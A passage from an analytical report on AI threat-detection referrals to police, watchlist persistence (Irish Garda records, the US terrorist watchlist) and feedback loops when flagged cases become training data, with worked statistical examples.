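The unresolved cases can greatly change the measured precision of referrals. Suppose the police reported back on 150 of 200 referrals. In 45 cases they found a real plan, in 60 they found no danger, and in the other 45 they couldn't tell. If only confirmed plans are counted, precision is 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. If every unresolved or unreported case had also been a real plan, it would be 70%. A company could honestly quote a figure near either end of this range, so it needs to publish the number of cases in every category.

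Arrests are a poor measure of whether a flag was right. Police may prevent an attack by getting someone into treatment without arresting anyone, and they may arrest someone who was only writing a story. Even a careful investigation sometimes can't establish what a person would have done, because the investigation may have changed their behaviour.

Threats are harder to evaluate than images because a reviewer can usually see what an image shows, but nobody can tell from reading a threat whether the writer will carry it out. SafetyKit tested OpenAI's new child-abuse classifier and found that it detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, according to Newsroom America.

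The difficulty doesn't explain why OpenAI has published only a total for its referrals. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives separate counts for several other kinds of disclosure. In the first half of 2026, governments made 146 requests for the content of conversations, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests, and the company sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child-abuse material. It could count referrals by country and outcome in the same way, although it would need help from the police to learn the outcomes.

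OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the reports will contain anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it has not committed to publishing the outcomes of referrals.

### Should the bar be lower?

Tumbler Ridge has led Canadian politicians to demand that companies report more. The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants national standards with clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that companies should be required to report violent threats because the only people checking the safety systems are the ones who profit from them.

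The argument for a lower bar for referral is that a company sees only the conversation. The police may know that the user has a gun, has threatened a neighbour or has just come out of hospital, and that knowledge may make a case urgent that looked doubtful to the company. If the company refers only conversations that are convincing on their own, the police cannot connect the others with what they already know.

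One precedent is the duty that US courts have placed on therapists. In 1969 a patient at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he planned to kill a woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the police but did not warn her, and the patient killed her. In 1976 California's highest court held that a therapist who has good reason to think a patient will seriously harm an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even if it means breaking confidentiality.

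The Tarasoff case supports a duty to act, but it gives weaker support for referrals. The therapist had referred his patient to the police, and the patient still killed Tatiana Tarasoff. A company's reviewer also sees only an account and doesn't know the person as a therapist would.

One argument against lowering the bar for referral is that more innocent people would come under suspicion. Suppose a company has 1,000 users a year whose cases fall just below its current bar, and two of them would go on to attack someone. If the company referred them all and the police stopped one of the two attacks, 998 harmless people would come under suspicion for one attack prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on whether the police discreetly check their own records or visit all those people at home and keep their names on file.

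OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it considers users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause to people and their families. After the attack, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said that Canada can protect people from imminent harm in a way that also protects privacy and includes "appropriate thresholds", according to Global News.

We can't tell how many harmless people OpenAI would have reported if its threshold for reporting had been low enough to include Van Rootselaar, because we don't know how many similar accounts it banned in 2025. Most people would probably want the police to see all of them if there were 20, but the police could not have investigated 20,000 properly and might have missed hers.

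A lower bar could also make people stop writing about violence. Huxiu notes that some people use chatbots for something close to psychological support, and may hide the thoughts they most need help with if they fear surveillance. The article offers no measurement of how many would do this. But the effect on attackers can at least be expressed as a condition. Let *r*<sub>1</sub> be the share of would-be attackers that the company refers under the old bar, *r*<sub>2</sub> the share it would refer under the new one if nobody changed their behaviour, and *s* the share who would go silent because of the change. The lower bar finds more attackers only if

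*s* < 1 − *r*<sub>1</sub> / *r*<sub>2</sub>

Suppose the company now refers 40% of attackers and a lower threshold would raise that to 60%. Lowering it would find more attackers as long as fewer than a third of them go silent in response. If exactly a third did, the company would find the same number as before and report many more harmless people.

Attackers can also disguise what they write, which has the same effect on the figures as silence. If Follman's account is right, Van Rootselaar learned to do this after a ban, without any contact with the police. So a high threshold for referral does not prevent evasion.

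Companies have options between banning an account and calling the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their child's account for breaking its rules on violence. It is also preparing to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and to pause accounts if this happens repeatedly. Companies can justify a lower bar for these steps because they don't put anyone's name in a police file, although telling a parent can also do harm, as it did when a school alert revealed a pupil's sexuality or gender identity to their family.

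For police referrals, there is a better case for relaxing the requirement that a threat be imminent than the requirement that it be credible. Trained staff had read several days of Van Rootselaar's conversations, and some were alarmed enough to argue for telling the police. Such cases will be much rarer than single messages with a high score. The police would still need enough staff to look into each one, and would need to know that the company's reviewers had disagreed.

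## Entries that stay after the reason has gone

Police who look into a referral may find that the writer was joking, or that somebody else was using the account. The case then ends, but the record of it may stay on file for years. *Persistence* is the survival of a record after the reason for it has gone, and it takes three forms:

- an entry that stays on a list after investigators have cleared the person
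- a score that stays on file after developers have replaced the model that produced it
- a copy that stays in another organisation's system after the first organisation has deleted the original.

Suppose a classifier gives "I'm going to finish him tonight" a score of 0.95, a company refers the case and the police put the account holder on a list. An officer visits him, learns that he was playing a fighting game and closes the case, but doesn't take his name off the list. A year later the company installs a better classifier, which would give the same message 0.05, but the police file still contains the old score. The police eventually delete the entry, but by then a neighbouring force has copied the list, and his name remains on the copy.

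An outdated score can be impossible to correct, because scoring the message again requires its text, which the company may have deleted to protect the user's privacy. Nobody can then check the score, so an organisation that deletes a message should delete its score as well. If it has a good reason to keep the score, it should also store the date, the model version and the threshold, so that later readers can see that the score came from software no longer in use.

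### Why removal lags behind addition

Whoever receives an alert has to deal with it, but nobody receives one when an entry goes out of date. To remove the entry, someone has to find it, decide that it is no longer justified and have the authority to delete it. If the analyst who made it has changed jobs, the entry may have no owner, and anyone who comes across it can assume that a colleague has a reason for keeping it.

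Officials also have more to fear from removing a name than from keeping it. If someone commits an attack after being taken off a list, investigators will find out who made the decision, whereas probably nobody will ever know if an official keeps an innocent person on the list for another ten years. Some caution is justified, because a wrong removal can lead to deaths. But officials suffer none of the harm of wrongly keeping a name, so even conscientious ones are likely to keep too many.

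The person with the best reason to object to an entry often doesn't know it exists. According to GAO, the US government's general policy is neither to confirm nor to deny that someone is on the terrorist watchlist, and the FBI instructs local police not to tell people they stop that they are listed. The government argues that suspects who learned of their status could change their behaviour, avoid detection or destroy evidence, and might work out how investigators had found them. That argument is strong when the suspicion is correct, but the secrecy also keeps people who were listed by mistake from pointing out the error.

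### How wrong entries pile up

Suppose a list gains 1,000 entries a year, and 10% of them are correct. Investigators resolve the correct entries in two years on average, because there is something to find and an arrest or trial settles the matter. The wrong entries stay for 20 years on average, because no event closes the file when an investigator finds nothing but can't be sure there was nothing to find.

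The list stops growing when entries leave as fast as they arrive. At that point, the number of entries of each kind equals the yearly additions multiplied by the average stay:

- right entries: 100 × 2 = 200
- wrong entries: 900 × 20 = 18,000

Only 200 of the 18,200 entries, or 1.1%, are right, although 10% of the new ones are. If *q* is the share of new entries that are right, and *T*<sub>right</sub> and *T*<sub>wrong</sub> are the average stays, the general formula is:

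share right = *q* × *T*<sub>right</sub> / (*q* × *T*<sub>right</sub> + (1 − *q*) × *T*<sub>wrong</sub>)

The decline takes time. The next table assumes, for simplicity, that every entry stays for exactly the average period.

| Age of the list | Right entries | Wrong entries | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 5 years | 200 | 4,500 | 4.3% |
| 10 years | 200 | 9,000 | 2.2% |
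| 20 years or more | 200 | 18,000 | 1.1% |

An auditor who tested the list after one year would find it about nine times as accurate as it eventually becomes, even if the people adding names never get any worse at their job. Better decisions about whom to add help, but decisions about whom to remove can help more:

| Change to the settled list | Right entries | Wrong entries | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
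| None | 200 | 18,000 | 1.1% |
| Half of new entries are right | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.1% |
| Wrong entries stay 5 years | 200 | 4,500 | 4.3% |
| Wrong entries stay 2 years | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Wrong entries stay 1 year, right ones 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 53% |

In the last row, removals have made the list far more accurate than the decisions that created it. That row also illustrates that correct entries don't always leave quickly, since a terrorist in hiding may stay at large for decades. A list becomes less accurate with age only if wrong entries stay longer than correct ones. Nobody can directly measure how long each kind stays on a real list, because that would require knowing which entries are wrong.

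If staff review every entry once a year but remove only one in 20 of the wrong ones each time, a wrong entry will stay on the list for 20 years on average. If they removed one in four, it would stay for four years on average, and the list would settle at 3,600 wrong entries.

Under the simplified assumption, the settled list's 2,000 entries from the past two years include all 200 right ones, and the 16,200 older entries are all wrong. The agency could delete the older entries without losing a real suspect, which is the basic argument for automatic expiry. Real cases do not divide so neatly, but an entry that has gone years without new evidence deserves less trust than it did at first. An agency might still defend the whole list by its average accuracy. If a missed threat is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should act on any chance above 1%, and the average entry has a 1.1% chance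 of being right. But that average combines new entries with older ones that are much less likely to be right. The calculation also counts only one false alarm per wrong entry, although a wrong entry can cause a new search or refusal every year.

### Cleared people in Irish police records

Ireland's national police force, An Garda Síochána, retains identifying details from reports of child sexual abuse material even after deciding that the material is harmless. The reports come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house that receives what companies such as Facebook and Google find when they scan messages and emails. Most of the flagged material was images and videos, so the case shows what a police force does with a mistaken flag, but not how well classifiers detect threats.

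The details are in ICCL's *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022). ICCL, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, sent the police questions in March 2021 and received answers that October. The force had received 4,192 referrals from the US centre in 2020 and gave this breakdown:

| Police description | Referrals in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Child abuse material | 852 |
| Not child abuse material | 471 |
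| Below the threshold | 606 |
| Age undetermined | 506 |
| Viral | 333 |
| Self-generated | 75 |
| Adult | 51 |
| IP address that could not be progressed further | 940 |

The police separately described 409 of the 4,192 referrals as "actionable" and said they had completed 265 files. The categories in the table add up to 3,834, which leaves 358 referrals unexplained. A year later, ICCL was still waiting for definitions of several terms. The 471 referrals that police judged not to be abuse material are 11% of the total. ICCL thinks the true number of false alarms is higher, because nobody outside the force knows what "below the threshold" covers. Police said the legal material that had set off referrals included children playing on a beach, nudist images and adult content.

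For every referral, including the 471, the police keep the report number, the date, the reporting company's name, and what their letter calls the "suspect email address", "suspect screen name" and "suspect IP address". Between 2017 and October 2021 they received about 21,200 referrals. If 11% of those were also harmless, the police would hold details from about 2,400 reports they had dismissed.

According to the same letter, the police's own data protection unit had advised that there "may be no legal basis" for keeping the email address, screen name and IP address when an image is clearly not abuse material, because keeping them may not be proportionate. The writer recommended asking the force's data protection officer for a definitive opinion. ICCL had not seen one when it published the letter in October 2022.

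The police then defended the practice publicly, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in *Gardaí defend policy of keeping data of cleared people*. They said that the data are in a separate database, open only to the specialist unit that assesses the referrals. If the unit finds no offence, it creates no crime record. The force said there is therefore "no impact on any person referenced in that data".

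These limits are valuable because, if the unit keeps to them, an officer at a traffic stop will not learn that a parent was once referred over a beach photo. But the police said they keep the details as intelligence in case they receive more information about the same people. So the claim that there is no impact can hold only until someone is reported again, when the old report may influence how seriously the unit takes the new one.

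Critics have sometimes claimed more than the evidence shows. Simon McGarr, a solicitor and data protection consultant, said the police had decided to keep innocent people's family photographs for reference (in RTÉ's *Data Protection Commission asked to investigate garda data retention*). The letter says only that the force keeps "actioned" referrals in full. ICCL asked whether the wrongly flagged images were also on file but got no answer. McGarr's objection to keeping the identifying details does not depend on the photographs, however. He said the force was holding the material indefinitely and could not cite a legal basis for doing so.

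ICCL asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission to open an inquiry. In October 2022 the commission said it had requested information from the police and was waiting for a reply. It does not appear to have announced a decision since.

### Reviewing the US terrorist watchlist

The US terrorist watchlist is much larger, and mistakes on it can have more serious effects. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a government watchdog, put the total at more than one million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. Agencies nominate people based on intelligence and investigations, so most entries probably did not begin with a machine-flagged message. The watchlist is still the best-documented example of how a government reviews a large list of suspects.

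GAO describes several ways an entry can be wrong or outdated. The information against someone may turn out to be false. An agency may have put an innocent traveller's details into a suspect's record. Or the entry may have been right at first, but the person has since broken off contact with a suspected terrorist.

Agencies remove a name through a process similar to the one for adding it, and the FBI's Threat Screening Center makes the final decision. For purely domestic terrorism, the FBI alone nominates people. If its investigation finds no link to terrorism, it is supposed to close the case and ask the centre to remove the person. This rule makes the FBI responsible for requesting the removal and ties the request to the outcome of an investigation. It is harder to see what would trigger a removal when the information came from an intelligence agency that has since turned to other work.

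The government has long said that it reviews Americans' entries every year. But the board found that the government "prioritizes acquiring new terrorism information over reviewing the existing information", and recommended formal procedures for periodic reviews. It also wanted agencies to check more actively whether the evidence behind Americans' entries is still reliable and whether anything counts in the person's favour. GAO similarly recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center set up an annual review of the Americans it had nominated, and that the Threat Screening Center monitor whether its own biannual reviews were on schedule.

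GAO made 24 recommendations in a non-public report in March 2025, and 23 were still open that August. All seven agencies had agreed with the recommendations, but five months is a short time to change their procedures. The National Counterterrorism Center told GAO that it prioritizes reviewing Americans' records and was working with the other agencies to speed up the complaints process. The oversight board is poorly placed to check on progress, because President Trump dismissed most of its members a few days after the board published its own report. Just Security describes it as effectively shut down.

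### What happens when people complain

People who have trouble at an airport or border can complain to a programme run by the Department of Homeland Security. GAO examined about 20,000 complaints that US citizens, nationals and permanent residents had made between December 2021 and September 2023. Most had nothing to do with the watchlist; some travellers, for example, had been picked at random for extra screening. In 289 cases, or about 1.5%, the person was on the watchlist or had been mistaken for someone who was.

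| Outcome of the complaint | People | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the entry | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 | 3% |

Of the 268 people who really were on the list, 33% came off it after complaining. These appear to be the same 268 people the oversight board counted, so the two reports are not separate evidence of a high removal rate.

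A third is a large share for a list that the government says it reviews every year. At least some of these entries had probably survived a routine review, and the agencies removed them only when a complaint made someone look again. But the figure doesn't show that a third of all entries are wrong, because people who complain may differ from those who don't, and the agencies may have removed some of the 88 because of recent changes. The 171 unchanged entries don't prove that the agencies were right about those people either, since a reviewer who hesitates to overturn a colleague's decision would also leave an entry in place.

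Only Americans on the No Fly List, the part of the watchlist that bars people from boarding, can have their status confirmed after a complaint. They may also learn the reasons, where the government thinks it can disclose them. Nine people asked for this information in the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, the government had moved one of them off the No Fly List, and the other eight cases were still open. The board wanted to extend confirmation to Americans on the Selectee List, which leads to extra airport screening, if they had repeatedly undergone that screening and had complained. It also suggested letting lawyers with security clearance see classified evidence.

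A lawsuit can force a much quicker review. When someone who has already complained about the watchlist also sues, the Threat Screening Center's complaints office asks the relevant agencies for any updates and gives them 10 days to reply. If the person no longer meets the criteria, the agencies may remove the entry. For ordinary complaints, GAO had to recommend that the agencies set overall time limits. Agencies can apparently review an old entry quickly when somebody sets a deadline. But most listed people cannot afford a lawsuit or do not know they have grounds for one.

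Just Security warns that people who win their case and are removed from the No Fly List can still face scrutiny, and that the government could put them back on the list for substantially the same reasons.

Fully correcting an entry may also require changes in several places, because information is copied between systems. The watchlist supplies names to systems used for visas, passports, policing and access to military bases. It receives information on international terrorism from a larger database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment. That database held about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, more than twice the number of people on the watchlist, so a person can have a record there without being on the list. GAO recommended time limits for removing or amending Americans' records in the larger database.

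### Rules on how long to keep a record

Under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive (2016), police may keep data in a form that identifies someone only as long as their purpose requires. Each country must set time limits either for deleting the data or for reviewing whether the police still need them. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which ICCL quotes against the Irish police, contains both rules. The directive sets no maximum number of years, so a force can hold a record indefinitely if it reviews the record regularly and keeps finding it necessary.

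When a police force corrects or erases someone's data because they are wrong or because it had no right to hold them, the directive also requires it to inform the organisations that received them, which must then correct or erase their copies. This works only if the force has a record of where it sent the data.

A US federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, requires agencies to review certain suspicion entries within five years. It applies to shared criminal intelligence systems that receive certain federal grants, but not to the terrorist watchlist. To enter a person, an agency needs reasonable suspicion that they are involved in crime, and the review must check that the entry still meets this test. If the agency keeps the entry, the file must show the reviewer's name, the date and an explanation.

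The five-year rule requires an official to act, and sign, to keep an entry, whereas the watchlist's procedures require an official to act to remove one. An official who wrongly keeps an entry can therefore be identified later, just like one who wrongly removes it.

The rule can still fail if reviewers renew entries routinely. In the earlier example, suppose reviewers check each wrong entry every five years. If they renewed none, the list would settle at 4,500 wrong entries. If they renewed half each time, the average stay would be ten years and the number would be 9,000. If they renewed three in four, the average stay would be 20 years and the number would be 18,000, the same as without the rule.

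### When a cleared record is useful

Keeping some record of a cleared person can be in that person's interest. The board found that 40% of people whom officials initially flag as possible matches to a watchlist entry turn out to be somebody else. If officials kept no record of the mistake, the traveller could face the same questioning on every trip. US border officials therefore create an "override" record for a traveller they have misidentified, and airport security has a Cleared List. GAO explains that a misidentified traveller can also receive a seven-digit number to enter when booking a flight, so that the airline check does not confuse them with the person on the watchlist again.

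A record of an earlier clearance could help an Irish parent in the same way. If software flags the same beach photo again, the unit could close the case without contacting anyone, but only if it knows it has already judged the picture harmless. The letter to ICCL does not mention the outcome among the details kept for every referral, although the police must record it somewhere, since they could count the 471. A file that contained only a "suspect email address" and a date would make the second report look worse.

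The police have a stronger argument for keeping a report that was inconclusive. Suppose one company reports an image in which the child's age is uncertain, and a year later another company reports a different image from the same email address. Each report might be too weak to justify an investigation, but together they could reveal a child in danger. If the police had deleted the first report, they could not connect the two. This argument applies well to the 506 referrals in which police could not determine someone's age, but much less well to a photo of children building a sandcastle.

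Repeated reports can also mislead, because software that wrongly flags one holiday photo will probably flag similar ones the next summer. Before giving weight to an old report, the unit needs to know what the image showed and why an officer dismissed the report.

Irish police also cited quality assurance and accountability as reasons to keep the files. Supervisors can't check whether officers dismissed real abuse if the files no longer exist. The Gist's *The Sandcastle Files*, a commentary on the police's statement, replies that such checks should happen before an investigation ends. That is reasonable for an individual decision, but some patterns emerge only later, such as one officer dismissing far more referrals than colleagues. An auditor looking for such a pattern would need the report number, the officer's decision and the reason for it, but not the parent's email address. The force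 could delete the identifying details after a short period for appeals and keep the rest.

IP addresses are the hardest of these details to justify keeping for long. Internet providers often reassign them, so the address in a 2020 report may belong to a different household by 2026. If police then receive a new report about that address, the old file could link the original picture to people who had nothing to do with it.

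## When flagged cases become training data

A record kept on file can also affect people who do not appear in it. Developers need examples of threats to train a classifier, and real threats are rare. An organisation that has reviewed alerts for a year already has messages that its reviewers marked as threatening. A new classifier trained on them may repeat the reviewers' mistakes on everyone's messages.

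The loop works like this:

1. The classifier flags some messages.
2. Reviewers confirm or dismiss the flags.
3. The organisation stores each decision as a *label*, the answer a classifier should learn to give for that message.
4. Developers train the next classifier on the labels.
5. The new classifier flags messages, and reviewers' decisions about them become labels in turn.

Nobody reads the messages that the classifier never flags, so they get no label. Developers can leave them out of the training data or count them all as harmless. The second option is correct for nearly all of them, but it mislabels every threat the classifier missed.

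### Two dialects

Suppose speakers of dialect A and speakers of dialect B each send 100,000 messages in total, including 100 real threats. The classifier flags 80% of the threats in both dialects. It also wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless messages in dialect A and 0.6% in dialect B, where friends' ordinary banter sounds hostile to outsiders. Reviewers confirm all the flagged threats and half of the false flags.

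| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 100 | 100 |
| Real threats flagged and confirmed | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless messages flagged | about 200 | about 600 |
| Harmless messages confirmed as threats | about 100 | about 300 |
| Messages labelled as threats | about 180 | about 380 |

Threats are equally common in both dialects, but dialect B has twice as many threat labels. If developers count unflagged messages as harmless, the next classifier will learn to treat a message in dialect B as about twice as likely to be a threat as one in dialect A. It will tend to give messages in dialect B higher scores, so more of the banter will reach reviewers.

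The labels also leave out the 20 threats that the classifier missed in each dialect. If developers test the old classifier against these labels, its recall will appear to be 100%, because it flagged every threat on record. A better classifier that caught some of those missed threats would look worse, because the test would count them as false alarms.

Careful review greatly reduces the distortion. If reviewers wrongly confirmed only 2% of the false flags (roughly the rate implied by the school records from Lawrence, Kansas), the labels would show about 84 threats in dialect A and 92 in dialect B.

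### Selective labels

*Selective labels* are labels that exist only for cases an earlier decision singled out. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. Judges may release people who seem reliable for reasons the files don't record, such as their manner in court. A model trained on the released defendants could then overestimate how likely those in jail would be to return if released.

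Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a way to compare a model with judges despite the missing outcomes. Their method, *contraction*, starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, because their outcomes are known. The model picks the riskiest of these defendants to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Researchers then count how many of the remaining defendants failed to return to court and compare the result with the stricter judge's record.

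A message classifier with one fixed threshold is equally strict every day, so it doesn't allow such a comparison, but one whose threshold moves with the workload does. On the quiet day in the earlier example, reviewers read messages scoring between 0.80 and 0.95 that nobody would have read on the busy day. Messages scoring below 0.80 had no labels on either day.

Statisticians often correct for missing cases by giving more weight to the few similar cases they do have. This works only if every kind of case had some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because some cases look so clear to the people deciding that they never enter the labelled data. If a gang uses a code word that the classifier always scores near zero, there are no labelled messages containing that word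 to weight.

Later methods are more rigorous, but they face the same limit. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new statistical tools that researchers have demonstrated on criminal justice data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where decision-makers saw information missing from the records. For some measures of error, its method can then give only a range of possible results. An exact result requires assuming that the recorded information explains which cases have labels, and that every kind of case had a chance of getting one.

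### Similar effects with different causes

Several other effects can make a prediction seem to confirm itself:

| Effect | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loop through selective labels | The record of who is dangerous | Reviewers confirm banter in dialect B, and the next classifier flags more of it |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | Behaviour, in the direction predicted | A pupil is so angry about a search after a false flag that he threatens the principal |
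| Performative prediction | Whatever the model is predicting, in any direction | A gang drops a code word after several arrests |
| Model collapse | The text a generative model writes, which loses rare content | A model trained on its own invented threats writes only the most common kind |

*Performative prediction* means prediction that changes what it predicts, and includes self-fulfilling predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the subject, describes adversarial loops, in which people react to a model's decisions in ways that influence later ones. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a scheme that sorts feedback loops by the part of the process they affect: the sample, the individual, the individual's recorded features, the outcome or the model.

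The remedy depends on whether false flags have changed people's behaviour or only the labels. The speakers of dialect B have not changed their behaviour, so accurate labels would show that they are no more dangerous than anyone else. If false flags had made some of them violent, accurate labels would record a real increase in violence, which developers could not undo by correcting the data.

### The urn model

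The best-known mathematical account of such a loop comes from predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where police should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents these records as coloured balls in an urn, red for crimes in neighbourhood A and black for crimes in neighbourhood B. Each day, one officer draws a ball, returns it and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

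The model makes several simplifying assumptions:

- There are two neighbourhoods with fixed crime rates.
- The records contain only the number of crimes.
- Police discover crime at its true rate wherever they patrol.
- At first, crimes enter the records only if the officer discovers them.

These assumptions are generous to the software, since they rule out prejudice and false arrests. The loop still goes wrong. Let *x* be the share of balls that belong to A, and let *λ*<sub>A</sub> and *λ*<sub>B</sub> be the crime rates. The expected share of new balls that belong to A is

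*x* × *λ*<sub>A</sub> / (*x* × *λ*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *x*) × *λ*<sub>B</sub>)

Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. If the urn starts half red and half black, about 52.4% of new balls will be black. The officer then visits B slightly more often, which adds more black balls. When 90% of the balls are black, 90.8% of the new ones will be. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually spends practically all the time in B, although a fair division would give A about 48% of the visits.

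If the crime rates are equal, the shares settle at a random level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. The officer might end up spending 70% of the time in one neighbourhood, and nobody could ever tell from the records that the two have the same crime rate.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and the rates are 10% and 11%, the paper's formula gives A 46.4% of the visits, close to the correct 47.6%. The distortion is larger when the rates differ more. At 5% and 15%, A would get 17.7% of the visits instead of 25%.

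The proposed correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days, the software ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there, but only 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, both neighbourhoods then add the same number of records on average. Ensign and colleagues tested this by filtering the data they fed into a published policing algorithm, without changing the algorithm. In 300 simulated years, its predictions varied a good deal but centred on the correct shares.

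The correction removes the effect of extra attention, but it doesn't distinguish real crimes from false ones. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail if discovered and reported crimes don't reflect the true crime rates. When reviewers mistake banter for threats, the cases they record don't reflect the true rate of threats.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The algorithm in that test came from PredPol, a US company that sold predictive policing software. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already applied it to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared the records with their own estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics.

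The estimate spread drug use fairly evenly across Oakland. But police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it would have sent police to target Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum explains that such software learns where police record crime, which may differ from where it happens.

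Lum and Isaac then tested for feedback by assuming that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them and adding those crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm predicted a growing gap in crime between the targeted areas and the rest of the city. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation doesn't measure how many extra crimes real patrols find.

Critics objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent comparison, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. The feedback result also does not depend on where drug users live. The study was also limited because it used PredPol's published algorithm rather than predictions the company had made for police (The Markup,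 2021).

PredPol's founders responded with evidence from Los Angeles. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared days when software chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. According to The Markup, they found that the overall arrest rate for people of colour was about the same on both kinds of day. This is good evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts on that measure, but the trial did not test the effect of years of retraining.

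Newer work complicates the Oakland result. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive software with ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses simple statistics to find high-crime areas. Both methods produced feedback loops. The predictive software was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some cases, the bias led to too much policing of white neighbourhoods.

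Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation in which crime was random and evenly spread. Hot spots still appeared in the predictions after 48 days, but not when the researchers removed the feedback. Another study, of Bogotá, used only crimes reported by victims. The software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police, whatever the true crime rate. Relying on reports from the public can therefore leave people unprotected, even though those reports do not depend on where police patrol.

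### When the loop grows, settles or corrects itself

A model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, analyse police who search Black pedestrians on weaker grounds than white ones. Those extra searches find contraband less often, so a model trained only on completed searches, and only to predict whether police found something, gives Black pedestrians lower risk scores. The more biased the police were, the fewer Black pedestrians the model would select. Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*.

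The result depends on what the developers use as a label. If the model learns to predict whom police searched, it inherits their bias. It also does so if developers count everyone who was not searched as carrying nothing. The theory further assumes that officers record what they find honestly. Applied to the two dialects, it gives these results:

| Source of the labels | Dialect A | Dialect B | Which looks more dangerous |
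|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' confirmations, with unflagged messages counted as harmless | 180 of 100,000 | 380 of 100,000 | B, by a factor of 2.1 |
| Reviewers' confirmations, flagged messages only | 180 of 280 (64%) | 380 of 680 (56%) | A, slightly |
| Accurate investigations, flagged messages only | 80 of 280 (29%) | 80 of 680 (12%) | A, by a factor of 2.4 |
| Accurate investigations, with unflagged messages counted as harmless | 80 of 100,000 | 80 of 100,000 | Neither |

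Training the next classifier on accurate investigations of flagged messages would lower the scores it gives to messages in dialect B, which should reduce false alarms. But the correction could go too far and lower the scores of real threats in that dialect too. The last row looks fair only because recall happens to be equal in both dialects. If the classifier caught 90 threats in dialect B and 60 in dialect A, dialect B would again look more dangerous.

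Whether training on flagged cases corrects the system's mistakes or repeats them depends mainly on whether the labels come from independent evidence or from people agreeing with the flag. A weapon found in a search is independent evidence, but an arrest based on the flag is not. Even the best investigations can correct only false alarms, because threats that nobody noticed are never investigated.

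Even when labels come from agreement, the loop can stabilize. Suppose that 300 false flags a year in dialect B have causes unrelated to the labels, such as new slang, and that each wrongly confirmed message leads the next classifier to flag 2.5 similar harmless messages. If *F* is this year's number of false flags and *c* is the share that reviewers confirm, next year's number is 300 + 2.5 × *c* × *F*.

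| Share of false flags confirmed | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 1,050 | 1,613 | Keeps growing |
| 30% | 600 | 750 | 863 | Settles at 1,200 |
| 20% | 600 | 600 | 600 | Stays at 600 |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 413 | Settles at 400 |

In general, let *a* be the number of false flags that have other causes and *g* the number of new false flags that each wrong label produces. The number of false flags keeps growing if *g* × *c* is 1 or more. Otherwise, it settles at *a* / (1 − *g* × *c*). The value of 2.5 is invented, and an organisation would have to measure its own.

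The number of alerts can't keep growing, because reviewers can read only so many. Under a capacity rule, false flags in dialect B would start to push messages in dialect A out of the queue. Speakers of B would come under more suspicion, and real threats in A would go unread.

### People who learn a model's bias

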